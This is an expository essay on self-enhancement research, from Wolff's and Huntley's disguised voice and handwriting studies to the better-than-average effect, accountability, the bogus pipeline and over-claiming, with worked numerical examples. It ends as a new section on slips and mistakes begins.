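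An average self-bonus would not show what Wolff described. If half the subjects rate their own sample 2 points too high and the other half rate it 2 points too low, the average is zero, although nobody was neutral. To detect this, a researcher has to measure each self-bonus's distance from zero. Single ratings are always somewhat erratic, so the researcher also has to compare that distance with a baseline, such as how far the same people's ratings of a randomly chosen stranger's sample differ from other people's ratings of it.

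### Huntley's three degrees of recognition

Wolff's subjects did not all fall neatly into those who recognised themselves and those who did not. Some presumably had a suspicion. Huntley, who took up the method in 1940, distinguished ratings by how far people recognised their own product. Wippler-De Bruin summarises his results and his interpretation of them as follows:

| Recognition | Self-rating | Huntley's explanation |
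|---|---|---|
| None | Favourable | A striving for self-esteem works without the person's knowledge |
| Partial | Most favourable | The person feels threatened, so the need for self-justification is stronger |
| Full | More moderate | The person is afraid of seeming pretentious |

If this pattern is right, people who know they are rating themselves hold back, and so rate themselves more modestly than when they only suspect the voice or handwriting is theirs. Asking people directly how highly they think of themselves would then give too low an answer.

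The order of the three ratings doesn't show how large the differences were, or whether they could have arisen by chance. Huntley could decide whose handwriting people saw, but not whether they recognised it, so the favourable rating may have caused the partial recognition. This would happen if people are more likely to suspect that a sample is theirs when they like it.

Suppose 100 people rate a disguised sample of their own handwriting and have no bias in its favour, so 50 like it and 50 dislike it. Of those who like it, 40% think it might be theirs, compared with only 10% of those who dislike it.

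| Recognition | Like it | Dislike it | Share who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| None | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In this example, people who partly recognise themselves give far more favourable ratings, even though nobody has favoured herself. The same process can't explain why people who recognise nothing rate themselves favourably, because it lowers their ratings, to 40% in this case. Huntley's result for no recognition is therefore harder to explain away than his peak at partial recognition.

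A better experiment would randomly assign people to see their own handwriting lightly, moderately or heavily distorted. The researcher would then compare ratings across the three levels, regardless of whether people said they recognised the writing. Distortion also makes handwriting uglier, but the researcher could correct for this by having other people rate the same distorted samples.

### Wish images, self-esteem and familiarity

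Wolff explained his results with ideas from psychoanalysis. He thought people repress the knowledge that the voice or handwriting is theirs, then project onto the supposed stranger their unconscious tensions and a "wish image", the person they would like to be. He called these judgements deep, but only if the judge's own words distinguished surface characteristics from underlying tendencies. Scorers have to decide whether a description meets this definition, and if they know which sample is the judge's own, they may find depth where they expect it.

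Wippler-De Bruin found repression the least satisfactory explanation. Repression by definition protects a person from something painful, so it is odd that it would lead to flattering judgements. Wolff answered that a guiding ideal counteracts the unpleasant experience and lets people judge themselves by their wish image. This makes the theory hard to test, because almost any strong reaction fits it. Harsh judgements can be attributed to inner tension and flattering ones to wish images.

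The theory makes one testable prediction. If people don't recognise themselves because they don't want to, they should miss their own voice or handwriting more often than their skill at recognising others would suggest. Wolff's subjects did miss their own voices, but the way people hear themselves speak accounts for that. Handwriting would be a better test, because people see their own more than anyone else's, and it looks the same to them as to others. Wolff wrote that self-judgements of handwriting showed the strongest resistance and the most expressive wish images. To support his theory, he would need to show that people fail to recognise their own mirrored handwriting more often than that of close friends.

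Huntley rejected wish images and argued that people have a general striving for self-esteem, which "may operate automatically and below the level of conscious report". This explains the favourable ratings without assuming repressed pain. To explain the ratings people give when they fully recognise their handwriting, he added a second motive, the fear of seeming pretentious, which depends on an audience. If he was right, these people should rate their handwriting higher when they are sure that nobody will see the ratings. People who do not recognise their handwriting should rate it the same either way, because they think they are praising a stranger and have no reason to worry about seeming immodest.

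The harsh self-judgements Wolff reported are hard to reconcile with Huntley's explanation, because a striving for self-esteem should not lead people to run themselves down. Either something else caused the harsh judgements, such as a strange-sounding recording, or the striving is weak or absent in some people.

Wippler-De Bruin also sets out a behaviourist explanation in which self-esteem plays no part. Judging one stranger after another makes people slightly insecure. Their own sample feels familiar, though they don't notice why, and this reduces their anxiety. They experience the relief as a good feeling about the sample and rate it highly.

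If familiarity explains the effect, a friend's voice should produce it too. Familiarity could also explain why ratings rise with partial recognition, when the feeling of familiarity is presumably stronger. But it doesn't explain why ratings fall when recognition is complete, so we would still need Huntley's explanation that people fear seeming pretentious.

| Explanation | Own sample, unrecognised | Own sample, fully recognised | Friend's sample, unrecognised |
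|---|---|---|---|
| Wish images | Strong feelings, favourable or harsh | Ordinary conscious judgement | No special effect |
| Self-esteem | Favourable | More moderate in front of others | No special effect |
| Familiarity | Favourable | Favourable | Favourable |

The last column separates familiarity from the other two interpretations. Wippler-De Bruin points out that different interpretations of the same material can all be true, so a person could like her voice both because it is familiar and because it is hers.

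People may also like their own handwriting because it suits their taste, even if they don't recognise it and self-esteem plays no part. They partly choose how they write. Someone who finds large loops vulgar will avoid making them, and will later like a page of her own neat, narrow letters as much as a stranger's page in the same style. A researcher could test this by including other people's samples that closely resemble the subject's own. The explanation is more plausible for handwriting than for voices, since people can change their accent and speed but not the size of their vocal tract.

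### How an unrecognised object can affect self-esteem

Huntley's explanation seems contradictory. A striving for self-esteem shouldn't make a man praise his own handwriting if he doesn't know it is his, because the praise can't raise his opinion of himself. The explanation works only if some part of his mind has recognised the handwriting without his being aware of it, which psychologists call subliminal recognition.

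The familiarity explanation requires less than Huntley's view does. For the sample to feel comfortable, the man must register that he has come across something like it before, but he doesn't have to register that it is his. Evidence that people register familiarity without noticing it therefore wouldn't be enough to confirm Huntley's view.

A person who says she didn't recognise her voice may still have had some information about whose it was. One can check by asking her afterwards to pick her own voice out of five. Suppose 100 people deny having heard themselves, and 35 then choose correctly, where chance would give 20. If $k$ of them know the answer and the rest guess, then:

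$$k + \frac{100 - k}{5} = 35$$

This gives a $k$ of about 19. The researcher has recorded 100 cases of non-recognition, but the choices look like those of a group in which 19 people knew and 81 guessed. Some of the 19 may have recognised their voice unconsciously. Others may have consciously suspected it was theirs but thought the suspicion too weak to mention, or kept quiet because they thought the experimenter wanted them not to notice. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that the information was there.

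Brain recordings have a similar limitation. *Paying attention to my voice or yours*, a study of electrical brain responses to spoken words, found that people's own voices produced stronger responses than strangers' voices in two components that researchers associate with attention. It found no link between these responses and the acoustic properties of the voices, so the difference probably came from whose voice it was. But listeners who consciously recognise their own voice would also be expected to pay more attention to it. To demonstrate subliminal recognition, researchers would need to find the stronger response in listeners who can't pick out their own voice even when they have to choose.

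Wippler-De Bruin saw that if people were shown to recognise their own voice or handwriting subliminally, psychologists could no longer call these self-judgements unrecognised. The ratings would also have to be interpreted differently. A favourable rating of a sample that the person does not recognise at all reflects taste or familiarity, whereas one that follows subliminal recognition is a judgement of herself, although she doesn't know she is making it.

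### Wippler-De Bruin's search for a personality test

Wippler-De Bruin wanted to use the effect for diagnosis, because some personality traits are hard to measure and ratings of disguised handwriting are easy to collect. If extraverts and introverts reliably differed in how favourably they rated their own disguised handwriting, a psychologist could learn about a person's extraversion without asking about it, giving the person no chance to present herself in a better light.

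She rejected this hypothesis because the experiments showed no clear linear relationship between extraversion and the ratings. The data did suggest a curved relationship, in which people in the middle of the extraversion scale differ from people at both ends. An ordinary correlation can miss such a pattern. But looking for a curve after failing to find a straight line gives researchers a second chance of finding something by luck, so the curve would need confirmation in a new group of people.

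She did, however, find the Wolff phenomenon with her own techniques, and concluded that it doesn't depend on those used by earlier researchers. This makes it less likely that Wolff's dictation machine or his choice of photographs produced the effect. She also published the failure of her main hypothesis at length and said that researchers are obliged to report unsuccessful attempts. Her willingness to report disappointing results makes the effect she did find somewhat more trustworthy.

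### Recent experiments with voices

According to a press release on Newswise, a 2013 study by Susan Hughes and Marissa Harrison asked 80 men and women to rate the attractiveness of recorded voices counting from one to ten. The researchers included three recordings of each participant's own voice without telling them. Participants rated their own voices higher than other raters did, and higher than they rated other people's voices.

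The two comparisons together are stronger evidence of self-favouring than either would be alone. People who are generous raters in general might rate their own voice higher than others rate it, but they would be generous to the other voices as well. If the participants happened to have attractive voices, that could explain why they preferred their own voice to the other voices, but not why they rated it higher than other people did. Both explanations would have to be true to account for the results without self-favouring.

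The study's weak point is that some participants may have recognised their own voices. Newswise reports only that the researchers believe most participants didn't realise their own voices were included. If 16 of the 80 did realise and gave themselves 2 extra points, while the other 64 showed no bias, the average self-rating would be 0.4 points too high, entirely because of people who knew they were rating themselves. Three recordings of each voice make the ratings more reliable but also give participants three chances to recognise themselves.

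Hughes was surprised by the results, because many people say they dislike hearing recordings of themselves. The results are compatible with this dislike if it comes from comparing the recording with the voice people hear in their head, which they have no reason to do when they think the voice is a stranger's. The dislike could then help explain why people rate a recognised voice more moderately, along with the modesty that Huntley proposed. The researchers mention familiarity as an alternative to self-favouring, since people tend to like what they have often encountered, even if they don't realise they have encountered it.

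*Mechanism underlying the self-enhancement effect of voice attractiveness evaluation* (2020) tested this alternative by having participants rate the attractiveness of a friend's voice as well as their own and strangers' voices. The researchers checked whether participants had recognised the voices they knew, and used a separate task to measure self-positivity bias, the tendency to connect oneself with positive things.

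| Voice | Recognised | Unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Higher ratings | Higher ratings |
| Friend's | Higher ratings | No reliable advantage |

The bottom row favours an explanation that involves the self over one based on familiarity alone. Only the person's own voice had an advantage when it went unrecognised, although an unrecognised friend should sound at least as familiar, because people normally hear a friend's voice through the air, as on a recording. People with a stronger self-positivity bias also gave a larger advantage to their own voices, but not to their friends' voices.

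The researchers concluded that familiarity and self-positivity both contribute, and that self-positivity could work implicitly. Their caution is reasonable, because a result that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. For example, if recognised friends gained 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.2, and unrecognised friends gained 0.3 with a standard error of 0.3, only the first gain would be significant, but the difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Few participants may have failed to recognise their friends, since people usually know their friends' voices. The link with self-positivity would be stronger evidence of an unconscious process if it also held among just the participants who failed to recognise their own voice.

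Like the older work, the two voice experiments found that people favour their own products without recognising them. Wolff, however, asked what kind of person a voice belonged to, while the recent experiments measured how attractive it sounded, and a voice can sound attractive without sounding honest or clever. The recent experiments also don't confirm Huntley's finding that this favouritism peaks at partial recognition. The 2020 experiment compared people who recognised their voice with people who didn't, so anyone with a vague suspicion was counted in one group or the other. Participants who recognised their own voice still favoured it, so any modesty they felt did not remove the advantage.

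### Flattering pictures of one's own face

Anyone with normal vision recognises a clear photograph of their own face, but an experimenter can alter the photograph slightly and see which version they take to be the real one. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch blended people's faces with more and less attractive ones. Participants tended to pick a version more attractive than their actual face. They did the same for a friend's face, but not for the face of someone they barely knew.

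These participants knew they were looking for themselves, so they were not judging themselves unknowingly. They recognised a flattering version of their face as their own. Felisberti and Musholt describe self-recognition as relying on a mental representation of one's face, part of a conscious body image. If that image is too flattering, a flattering photograph will match it better than an accurate one.

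This supports the suspicion that Huntley's peak may arise because liking a sample makes people more likely to recognise it as their own. A person with a flattering idea of her own handwriting would be more likely to think "that could be mine" when a sample looks good. The result for the friend's face also complicates the self-esteem explanation, because people recognised a flattering version of someone else. They may have a favourable picture of anyone they like, including themselves.

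## How self-esteem and self-presentation change self-ratings

Outside experiments with disguised voices and handwriting, people who rate themselves know whom they are rating and often know who will read the answer. Two separate steps can then make a rating wrong. The person may have a false belief about herself, and she may say something other than what she believes:

$$\text{statement} - \text{truth} = (\text{belief} - \text{truth}) + (\text{statement} - \text{belief})$$

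Suppose a job applicant would score 60 on a test, believes he would score 70, and tells the interviewer 80. Half of his error is an honest mistake and half is exaggeration. Getting him to say exactly what he believes would remove only the exaggeration. Another applicant with the same ability and the same belief says 60 because he doesn't want to boast, so his answer is correct only because his modesty happens to cancel his mistake.

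### When a judgement touches self-esteem

People mind being bad at some things more than others. Sherif, in *Some methodological remarks related to experimentation in social psychology*, quotes William James, who was mortified if others knew more psychology than he did but was content to know no Greek. James expressed self-esteem as success divided by pretensions (what one aspires to). People can therefore protect their self-esteem by overestimating their success or by giving up the ambition.

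Gordon Allport, and later Muzafer Sherif and Hadley Cantril, used "ego-involvement" for the state in which a judgement bears on a person's self-esteem. Experimenters needed a way to produce this state, and they didn't all define it the same way. Shedd and Angelino report in *The Effect of Ego-Involvement on Learning* that one psychologist counted people as ego-involved whenever the experiment got them emotionally involved.

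Sherif reports a 1941 experiment in which Klein and Schoenfeld had people do various tasks and rate their confidence. Their ratings were more uniform across the tasks when they were told that the results would go into the university's files. For example, a student might be 80% confident about vocabulary, 50% about arithmetic and 20% about puzzles when nothing is at stake, but close to 50% about all three when the results go on file. A reader of the second set would learn how confident she generally is, but little about which task she does best. If ratings become more uniform while performance still varies from task to task, they discriminate less well.

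Greater uniformity doesn't mean that confidence rose or fell. The experiment also can't separate what the students believed from what they reported, because a university file both raises the stakes and adds an audience. The students may have felt differently about their answers, or they may have wanted to look consistent to whoever read the file.

Sherif thought people judge themselves against a frame of reference, and that self-esteem influences which frame they use. He did not think ego-involvement was a special force. As evidence he describes a 1939 experiment by Chapman and Volkmann, who asked students how well they expected to do on a 50-question literature test. Students who first saw a score attributed to literary critics lowered their expectations, while those who saw a score attributed to workers on a government relief programme raised theirs. In a second experiment, such comparisons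 did not significantly change the expectations of students who had already taken two sessions of a mental test and knew their scores. People seem to rely on comparisons with others mainly when they have no record of their own performance.

### The better-than-average effect

Many abilities and traits have no agreed test, so psychologists often ask people to compare themselves with an average person. If a group's members are typical of the people they compare themselves with, their ratings should average out at the neutral point, which means no better or worse than average. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 people. The average self-rating was 0.78 standard deviations above the neutral point, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.84. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about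 78% of people rated themselves more favourably than average.

Individual surveys give similar figures. Of a million American students who took a university entrance test in the 1970s, 60% said they were above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. At the University of Nebraska, 94% of the teaching staff called themselves above-average teachers.

Such percentages don't prove that anyone is wrong. If nine drivers in ten have had one accident and the tenth has had eleven, the average is two, and nine in ten really are better than average. Asking people what percentage of others they outperform avoids this problem, because only half of a group can be above its median. Zell and colleagues found a smaller but clear effect with this method (0.62). Even then, if 78 people in 100 claim to be in the top half, at least 28 of them are mistaken, but the claims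 alone don't show which ones.

The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), and the figure for abilities is less certain. When Zell and colleagues assumed that journals had strongly preferred to publish positive findings, the overall effect fell to 0.50 and the effect for abilities fell to 0.09. This was the harshest assumption they tried, and they found little sign that publication had been so selective.

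### Vague traits and unwelcome feedback

In a 1989 paper that Zell and colleagues cite, Dunning and his co-authors found that people favour themselves more on loosely defined traits. Sedikides, Horton and Gregg (2007) describe the same finding as weaker self-enhancement on unambiguous traits. The usual explanation is that people choose whichever definition of a vague trait suits them, as when a basketball player rates her athleticism by her best sports.

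When people define a trait by their own strengths, most can rate themselves above the median without misjudging any skill. Suppose leadership consists of organising people and persuading them, and that the two skills are unrelated. A quarter of people will be below the median in both. If everyone defines leadership as the skill they are better at, the other 75% can correctly say that they are above the median. With three such skills, the figure is 88%. Ratings of "leadership" will therefore show large overplacement, while separate ratings of each skill will show none.

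People may choose these definitions because they are flattering, or they may have developed the qualities they already thought were important. A manager who thinks that good leaders are well organised will work at being organised. She then meets her own standard without having chosen it to flatter herself, and would honestly apply it to anyone else.

Zell and colleagues cite evidence that people also discount negative feedback about themselves more often than positive feedback, and remember the positive better. Suppose a teacher hears five compliments and five criticisms, all equally trustworthy. She accepts the compliments without checking them, but looks into the criticisms and finds reasons to dismiss two. Her evidence is then five to three in her favour. Both dismissals may have been reasonable, but she would also have found reasons to dismiss some of the compliments if she had looked.

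It is less clear that people demand more evidence before accepting criticism because it hurts. In an experiment with 172 people, *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback* tested how people respond to good or bad results on an anagram test. The findings generally supported the prediction that people's feelings would depend mainly on whether the feedback was flattering, and their view of its accuracy mainly on whether it matched what they already thought of themselves. Someone with a low opinion of herself may therefore dislike a bad result and still believe it. Most people think well of themselves, so unwelcome feedback usually also surprises them, and it isn't irrational to ask for more evidence before accepting something surprising.

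### Explanations that need no motive

In *Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides and Gregg (2008) point out that "self-enhancement" can refer to an observed effect, an ongoing process, a personality trait or an underlying motive. The better-than-average effect is self-enhancement in the first sense, which doesn't imply that a wish to feel good causes it.

One alternative is that people think mainly about themselves. A woman asked how she compares with other cyclists notices that she rides well and forgets that nearly everyone does. *When good = better than average* calls this differential weighting. People give their own skill more weight than other people's, perhaps because information about themselves is more accessible, vivid or reliable. If so, people should place themselves too low on tasks that nearly everyone does badly, because they will forget that others do badly too.

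Kruger tested this prediction in *Lake Wobegon be gone!* (1999). In his first study, he asked 37 Cornell students to place themselves among their classmates on eight abilities. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman repeated that study in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022), asking 240 American online workers to compare themselves with other such workers on the same abilities. The figures are average self-placements in percentiles, so an unbiased group would average 50.

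| Ability | Kruger, 1999 | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer mouse | 59 | 71 |
| Driving | 65 | 65 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64 | 61 |
| Saving money | 62 | 63 |
| Telling jokes | 47 | 52 |
| Playing chess | 28 | 41 |
| Programming | 25 | 41 |
| Juggling | 27 | 32 |

People placed themselves well below average on the difficult abilities other than telling jokes. The same pattern appears in the seven studies from Zell and colleagues' review that compared easy and hard abilities directly, where the effect was 1.10 for easy abilities and −0.52 for hard ones.

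A general wish to feel superior can't explain the whole table, because it wouldn't lead people to place themselves at the 27th percentile. The replication gives only weak support to a narrower account, drawn from James, in which people want to feel superior only at things they care about, which for almost everyone excludes juggling. People did rate the easy abilities as more desirable, but when Korbmacher and colleagues analysed the ratings together, desirability added little. One more point of self-rated skill, on a ten-point scale, went with a placement about 7 percentiles higher, compared with about half a percentile for one more point of desirability.

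Korbmacher and colleagues also randomly assigned other participants to easier or harder versions of the same activities. People asked about driving an automatic car in their own country placed themselves at the 66th percentile, while those asked about driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road, placed themselves at the 41st. For cycling, the figures were 66 on a flat road and 49 on a long climb. Saving money was an exception, at about 63 whether the goal was to save 3% or 20% of income. But participants had rated saving 20% as only about one point harder, so the two versions hardly differed in difficulty.

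These results may not even require people to neglect others. Moore and Healy, whose measures of overconfidence came up earlier, argue that people simply know more about themselves. Suppose a student expects scores of about 70 on a quiz. It turns out to be hard, and she thinks she got 40. She concludes that her classmates also struggled, but she is less sure about them, so she lowers her estimate of their scores only halfway, to 55. She now thinks she is 15 points behind, although everybody got 40. If $w$ is the share of her surprise that she applies to other people, then:

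$$\text{believed advantage} = (1 - w) \times (\text{own score} - \text{expected score})$$

With $w$ at one half, scoring 90 on an easy quiz makes her think she is 10 points ahead. This is reasonable, because part of her surprise might come from her own good or bad day. This account also predicts that she will stop misplacing herself once she learns how the others did. But in experiments cited by Korbmacher and colleagues, feedback reduced over-optimism about easy tasks and pessimism about hard ones only under restrictive conditions, and participants didn't carry the lesson over to new situations.

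The larger effect for personality traits fits two explanations. People often cite it as evidence for the motive account, because honesty matters more to most people than cycling does. But honesty is also easy. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so a person who thinks only of her own record will find it good and conclude that she is unusually honest.

Other evidence is harder to explain without a motive. The effect remains at 0.70 when people rate themselves and the average person on separate scales, which don't ask for a comparison. In an experiment that Zell and colleagues describe, people who had just received bad feedback about their intelligence placed themselves further above average than people who had received none. In another, researchers showed participants their own earlier self-ratings but presented them as the average person's. The participants still rated themselves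 higher than this supposed average. Lack of information about others can't explain this result, because the researchers had supplied that information.

Some of this evidence fits a third account, self-verification, which holds that people seek to confirm what they already think about themselves. On this account, a woman who is sure she is clever may respond to a bad test result by recalling her successes because the result contradicts her view of herself, not because it hurts. For abilities, difficulty explains more than any motive does, since it can reverse the effect. For traits such as honesty and kindness, researchers have rarely separated the explanations, and a motive probably contributes.

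### Accountability

The evidence so far is about what people say about themselves, which some of them may not believe. Researchers can investigate this by changing the consequences of a false report. If people exaggerate only to impress, they should stop when exaggerating becomes risky.

*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, by Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, reports four experiments in which students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore Mars or, in the later experiments, Saturn. The students then graded their own essays for qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness. After writing but before grading, some students learned that they would have to justify their grades in conversation with someone described as an award-winning doctoral student in logic and English composition. The others learned that their grades would be anonymous.

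In the first experiment, accountable students gave themselves an average of 6.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.8 for the others. In the second, which used an eleven-point scale, the averages were 7.7 (slightly below a B) and 9.4 (between a B-plus and an A-minus). Half the students in the second experiment heard that Chris was a pupil at the local high school. They graded themselves higher than students who expected the expert, but accountability lowered self-grades with either audience.

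The third experiment separated having to justify a grade from being identifiable:

| Condition | Average self-grade (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Justify the grades in person | 7.2 |
| Justify the grades anonymously in writing | 7.9 |
| No justification, anonymous | 8.3 |

The two anonymous groups didn't differ significantly, so having to give reasons had little effect unless a particular person had to answer for them.

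The students wrote their essays before they heard about Chris, and what they heard was assigned at random, so the essays should have been equally good on average. At least one group therefore misgraded its work. The researchers compared the groups' grades only with each other, not with an independent grader's, so the anonymous students may have been too generous or the accountable ones too harsh.

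Accountable students may have lowered their opinions of their essays rather than just hidden high ones. In the fourth experiment, students who expected to be evaluated also concentrated more on their weaknesses as writers, and a follow-up, *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, identified this focus as the mechanism. A student who has spent five minutes thinking about her weak transitions may really believe that her essay is worse. Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the wish to make a good impression from the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself.

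Still, these students rated themselves more generously in private than in public, the opposite of what boasting would have produced. Huntley's finding that people rate their handwriting more moderately when they fully recognise it fits the same pattern.

### Money for accuracy

A bet tests sincerity more directly, because people who boast insincerely stand to lose money. Zell and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Williams and Gilovich in which people who thought they were above average were willing to bet that they would outrank others on an objective test. People also still overestimated themselves when Ehrlinger offered money for accurate self-estimates, as described earlier.

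A payment works best if honesty is the most profitable answer. One such payment deducts a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If someone believes that her chance of success is $p$ and states $q$, she expects a penalty of:

$$p(1 - q)^2 + (1 - p)q^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest when the probability a person states, $q$, equals the probability she believes, $p$. A woman who believes she has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says 60%, and 0.33 if she says 90%. If her statement drops from 90% to 60% when the penalty is introduced, she had added 30 percentage points to impress others. If it stays at 90%, she probably believes it, unless the penalty is too small for her to care about.

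The betting results therefore indicate that much of the better-than-average effect reflects what people sincerely believe about themselves. However, these results apply only to abilities that a test can measure. The effect is largest for traits such as kindness, where bets are hard to settle, so there is weaker evidence that people's self-ratings on those traits are sincere.

### The sham lie detector

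Researchers can pretend to have a way of checking claims about things only the speaker can know. Jones and Sigall (1971), in *The Bogus Pipeline*, proposed convincing people that a machine could read the direction and strength of their emotional responses. The experimenter first makes the machine seem to work, then asks participants to predict what it will show about their attitudes. Jones and Sigall assumed that people don't want a machine to contradict them, so they would report what they really thought.

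Ostrom (1973), in *The bogus pipeline*, doubted that the procedure was better than an ordinary rating scale, except perhaps in sensitivity. Jones and Sigall (1973), in *Where there is ignis, there may be fire*, replied with the fairly limited claim that it is useful in certain settings where people would otherwise give socially desirable answers. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that the machine made answers less socially desirable. The effect was larger when people had to guess what the machine would show, as in the original procedure.

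A less flattering answer may still be inaccurate, since a nervous person might confess to more than he feels. Reports of behaviour provide a clearer test than reports of attitudes. In *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley pooled studies of smoking and found that more people reported smoking frequently when they believed a detector was in use. Few non-smokers have a reason to invent a smoking habit, so most of the additional reports were probably true.

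A sham lie detector can make smokers admit that they smoke because they already know it. It would do much less to correct a man who overrates his sense of humour, because he believes his own rating. This may be why the sham detector changes reports of smoking, while financial incentives leave most overestimation of ability in place.

### Invented items

Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published another method, the over-claiming technique, in 2003. People rate how familiar they are with each item on a list of names, events and terms, some of which don't exist. Anyone who claims to know an invented item has claimed too much, and the researcher can tell this without testing what the person really knows. The method requires no audience, payment or machine.

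Suppose two applicants look at 50 real programming tools and 10 invented ones:

| Applicant | Real tools claimed | Invented tools claimed | Likelihood ratio of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 | 4 |
| Second | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 1 |

Both applicants claim the same number of real tools, so they would score equally on an ordinary questionnaire. But the first is four times as likely to claim a real tool as an invented one, so her claims are useful evidence. The second claims real and invented tools at the same rate, so his claims don't show which tools he has come across. These ratios are rough because there are only ten invented items, and an employer would want a longer list before rejecting anyone.

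A person who claims to recognize an invented name may be mistaken rather than dishonest. The name may resemble a real one, and a person who reads a lot will find many names vaguely familiar. A researcher could separate dishonesty from honest mistakes by warning half the participants that some items are fake. The false claims that the warning prevents are probably deliberate or careless, while those that remain are more likely to be errors of memory.

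### Modesty and culture

Self-presentation can also lower a rating. In *The Importance of Being Modest*, Sedikides, Gregg and Hart describe modesty as highly valued in Western society and as hard work. They quote Jules Renard's description of it as "the kind of pride least likely to offend". A modest statement can therefore serve the same purpose as a boast. A surgeon who tells colleagues that an operation "went all right" may be protecting her reputation as much as a job applicant who exaggerates.

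Psychologists disagree about whether the better-than-average effect is universal or a product of Western culture. Across all the studies they collected, Zell and colleagues found no significant difference between East Asian samples and those they classed as European American, which included samples from Australia and Britain. But the studies had asked about different traits in different ways. In 11 comparisons where the same researchers tested both groups in the same way, the effect was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians.

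Three of these comparisons distinguished between kinds of trait:

| Traits | European Americans | East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Individualistic, such as independent or unique | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Collectivistic, such as cooperative or loyal | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Defenders of a universal motive take this to mean that people everywhere feel superior in whatever their culture values. Their opponents distinguish wanting to be a good person by one's culture's standards from dwelling on one's merits. An employee who wants to be good by those standards could constantly look for faults in herself to correct, which would lead her both to try harder and to rate herself lower.

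Three comparisons are too few to settle this, and the pattern has other possible explanations. If nearly everyone in a group is cooperative, cooperation is an easy trait to have there, and people who consider mainly their own behavior when comparing themselves with others will rate themselves above average in it even if they have no wish to see themselves favorably. East Asian participants may also believe they are independent but think it immodest to say so. Offering bets, or comparing anonymous with identifiable answers, in both cultures would show how much of the difference is in what people say rather than what they believe.

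### What this means for questionnaires

Questionnaires can be useful even when everyone exaggerates, because many of them serve to compare people or traits and not to measure anyone's exact level. Which comparisons work depends on who shares the bias. Suppose a person's rating is her true level plus two kinds of inflation:

$$r_{ij} = t_{ij} + a_j + b_i$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is person $i$'s true level on trait $j$, $a_j$ is how much everyone overrates themselves on that trait, and $b_i$ is how generous person $i$ is to herself on every trait. In this example, people overrate their writing by 1 point and their arithmetic by 0. Anna is generous to herself by 2 points and Ben by 0.

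| | True writing | True arithmetic | Rated writing | Rated arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Anna rates her writing 3 points above its true level. Comparing her writing rating with Ben's removes the inflation they share but not her additional generosity, so she seems 3 points better than him when she is 1 point better. Comparing her writing rating with her arithmetic rating removes her generosity but not the inflation specific to writing, so the gap appears to be 3 points when it is 2. Comparing Anna's gap between writing and arithmetic with Ben's removes both errors. She rates her writing 3 points above her arithmetic and he rates his 1 point above, and the difference of 2 is correct. A manager could use these ratings to decide which of the two should write the report and which should check the figures, but not to decide whether either of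 them is good enough.

The same reasoning applies to groups and to changes over time. A company that compares its applicants with anonymous volunteers will find that the applicants rate themselves unusually high or low simply because they gave their names. A training course can raise self-ratings by making people more pleased with themselves, or lower them by showing how much there is to learn. In either case, the inflation differs between the two sets of ratings, so comparing them doesn't cancel it out.

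Even if everyone's self-rating is biased by the same amount, a scale that is too short can erase the differences between people. If three people whose accurate ratings would be 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 each add 3 points, all of them will choose 10, and nobody can tell from the ratings how they rank.

Correlations between two self-ratings are also hard to interpret. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, a meta-analysis of 299 samples, found that people with unrealistically positive views of themselves reported better personal adjustment, which includes life satisfaction and low depression. Zell and colleagues found a correlation of .33 between the better-than-average effect and life satisfaction. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects on his blog, Replication Index, that people who rate themselves generously will do so on both questionnaires, so their answers would correlate even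 if positive illusions had no benefit.

A short calculation shows that this objection is serious. Suppose two traits are completely unrelated, but people differ in how generously they rate themselves, and each person is equally generous on both. The ratings will then correlate:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the true levels of each trait and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of people's generosity. If $\sigma_b^2$ is half of $\sigma_t^2$, the correlation is .33, the same as the correlation with life satisfaction.

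Asking someone else to rate the person's well-being avoids the problem, because a friend doesn't share her tendency to rate herself favourably. Schimmack notes that the same meta-analysis contained 22 studies with such ratings, and that the correlation in them was only .12. He and Hyunji Kim then studied 458 students and both their parents. They found no significant relationship between a family member's tendency to rate himself favourably and the part of his well-being on which all three family members agreed. Relatives may miss some private benefits, so the result doesn't rule them out. But researchers can't find out whether flattering self-ratings are good for people by asking the same people to rate their own well-being.

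## How people find and miss their own errors

To correct their own error, a person must first notice a sign that something is wrong, such as a total that looks too large. They must then find the source, work out what went wrong there, and fix it.

Modest failure rates at each step of correcting an error add up. Suppose a bookkeeper notices that something is wrong after 70% of her errors, finds the faulty entry in 80% of those cases, diagnoses 90% of the entries she finds, and properly corrects 90% of those she diagnoses. She will fix only about 45% of her errors.

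### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists distinguish slips, in which a person intends the right action but does something else, from mistakes, in which she does what she intended but the plan was wrong. Typing "form" for "from" is a slip. A student who divides by the wrong number because she misunderstood the formula has made a mistake.

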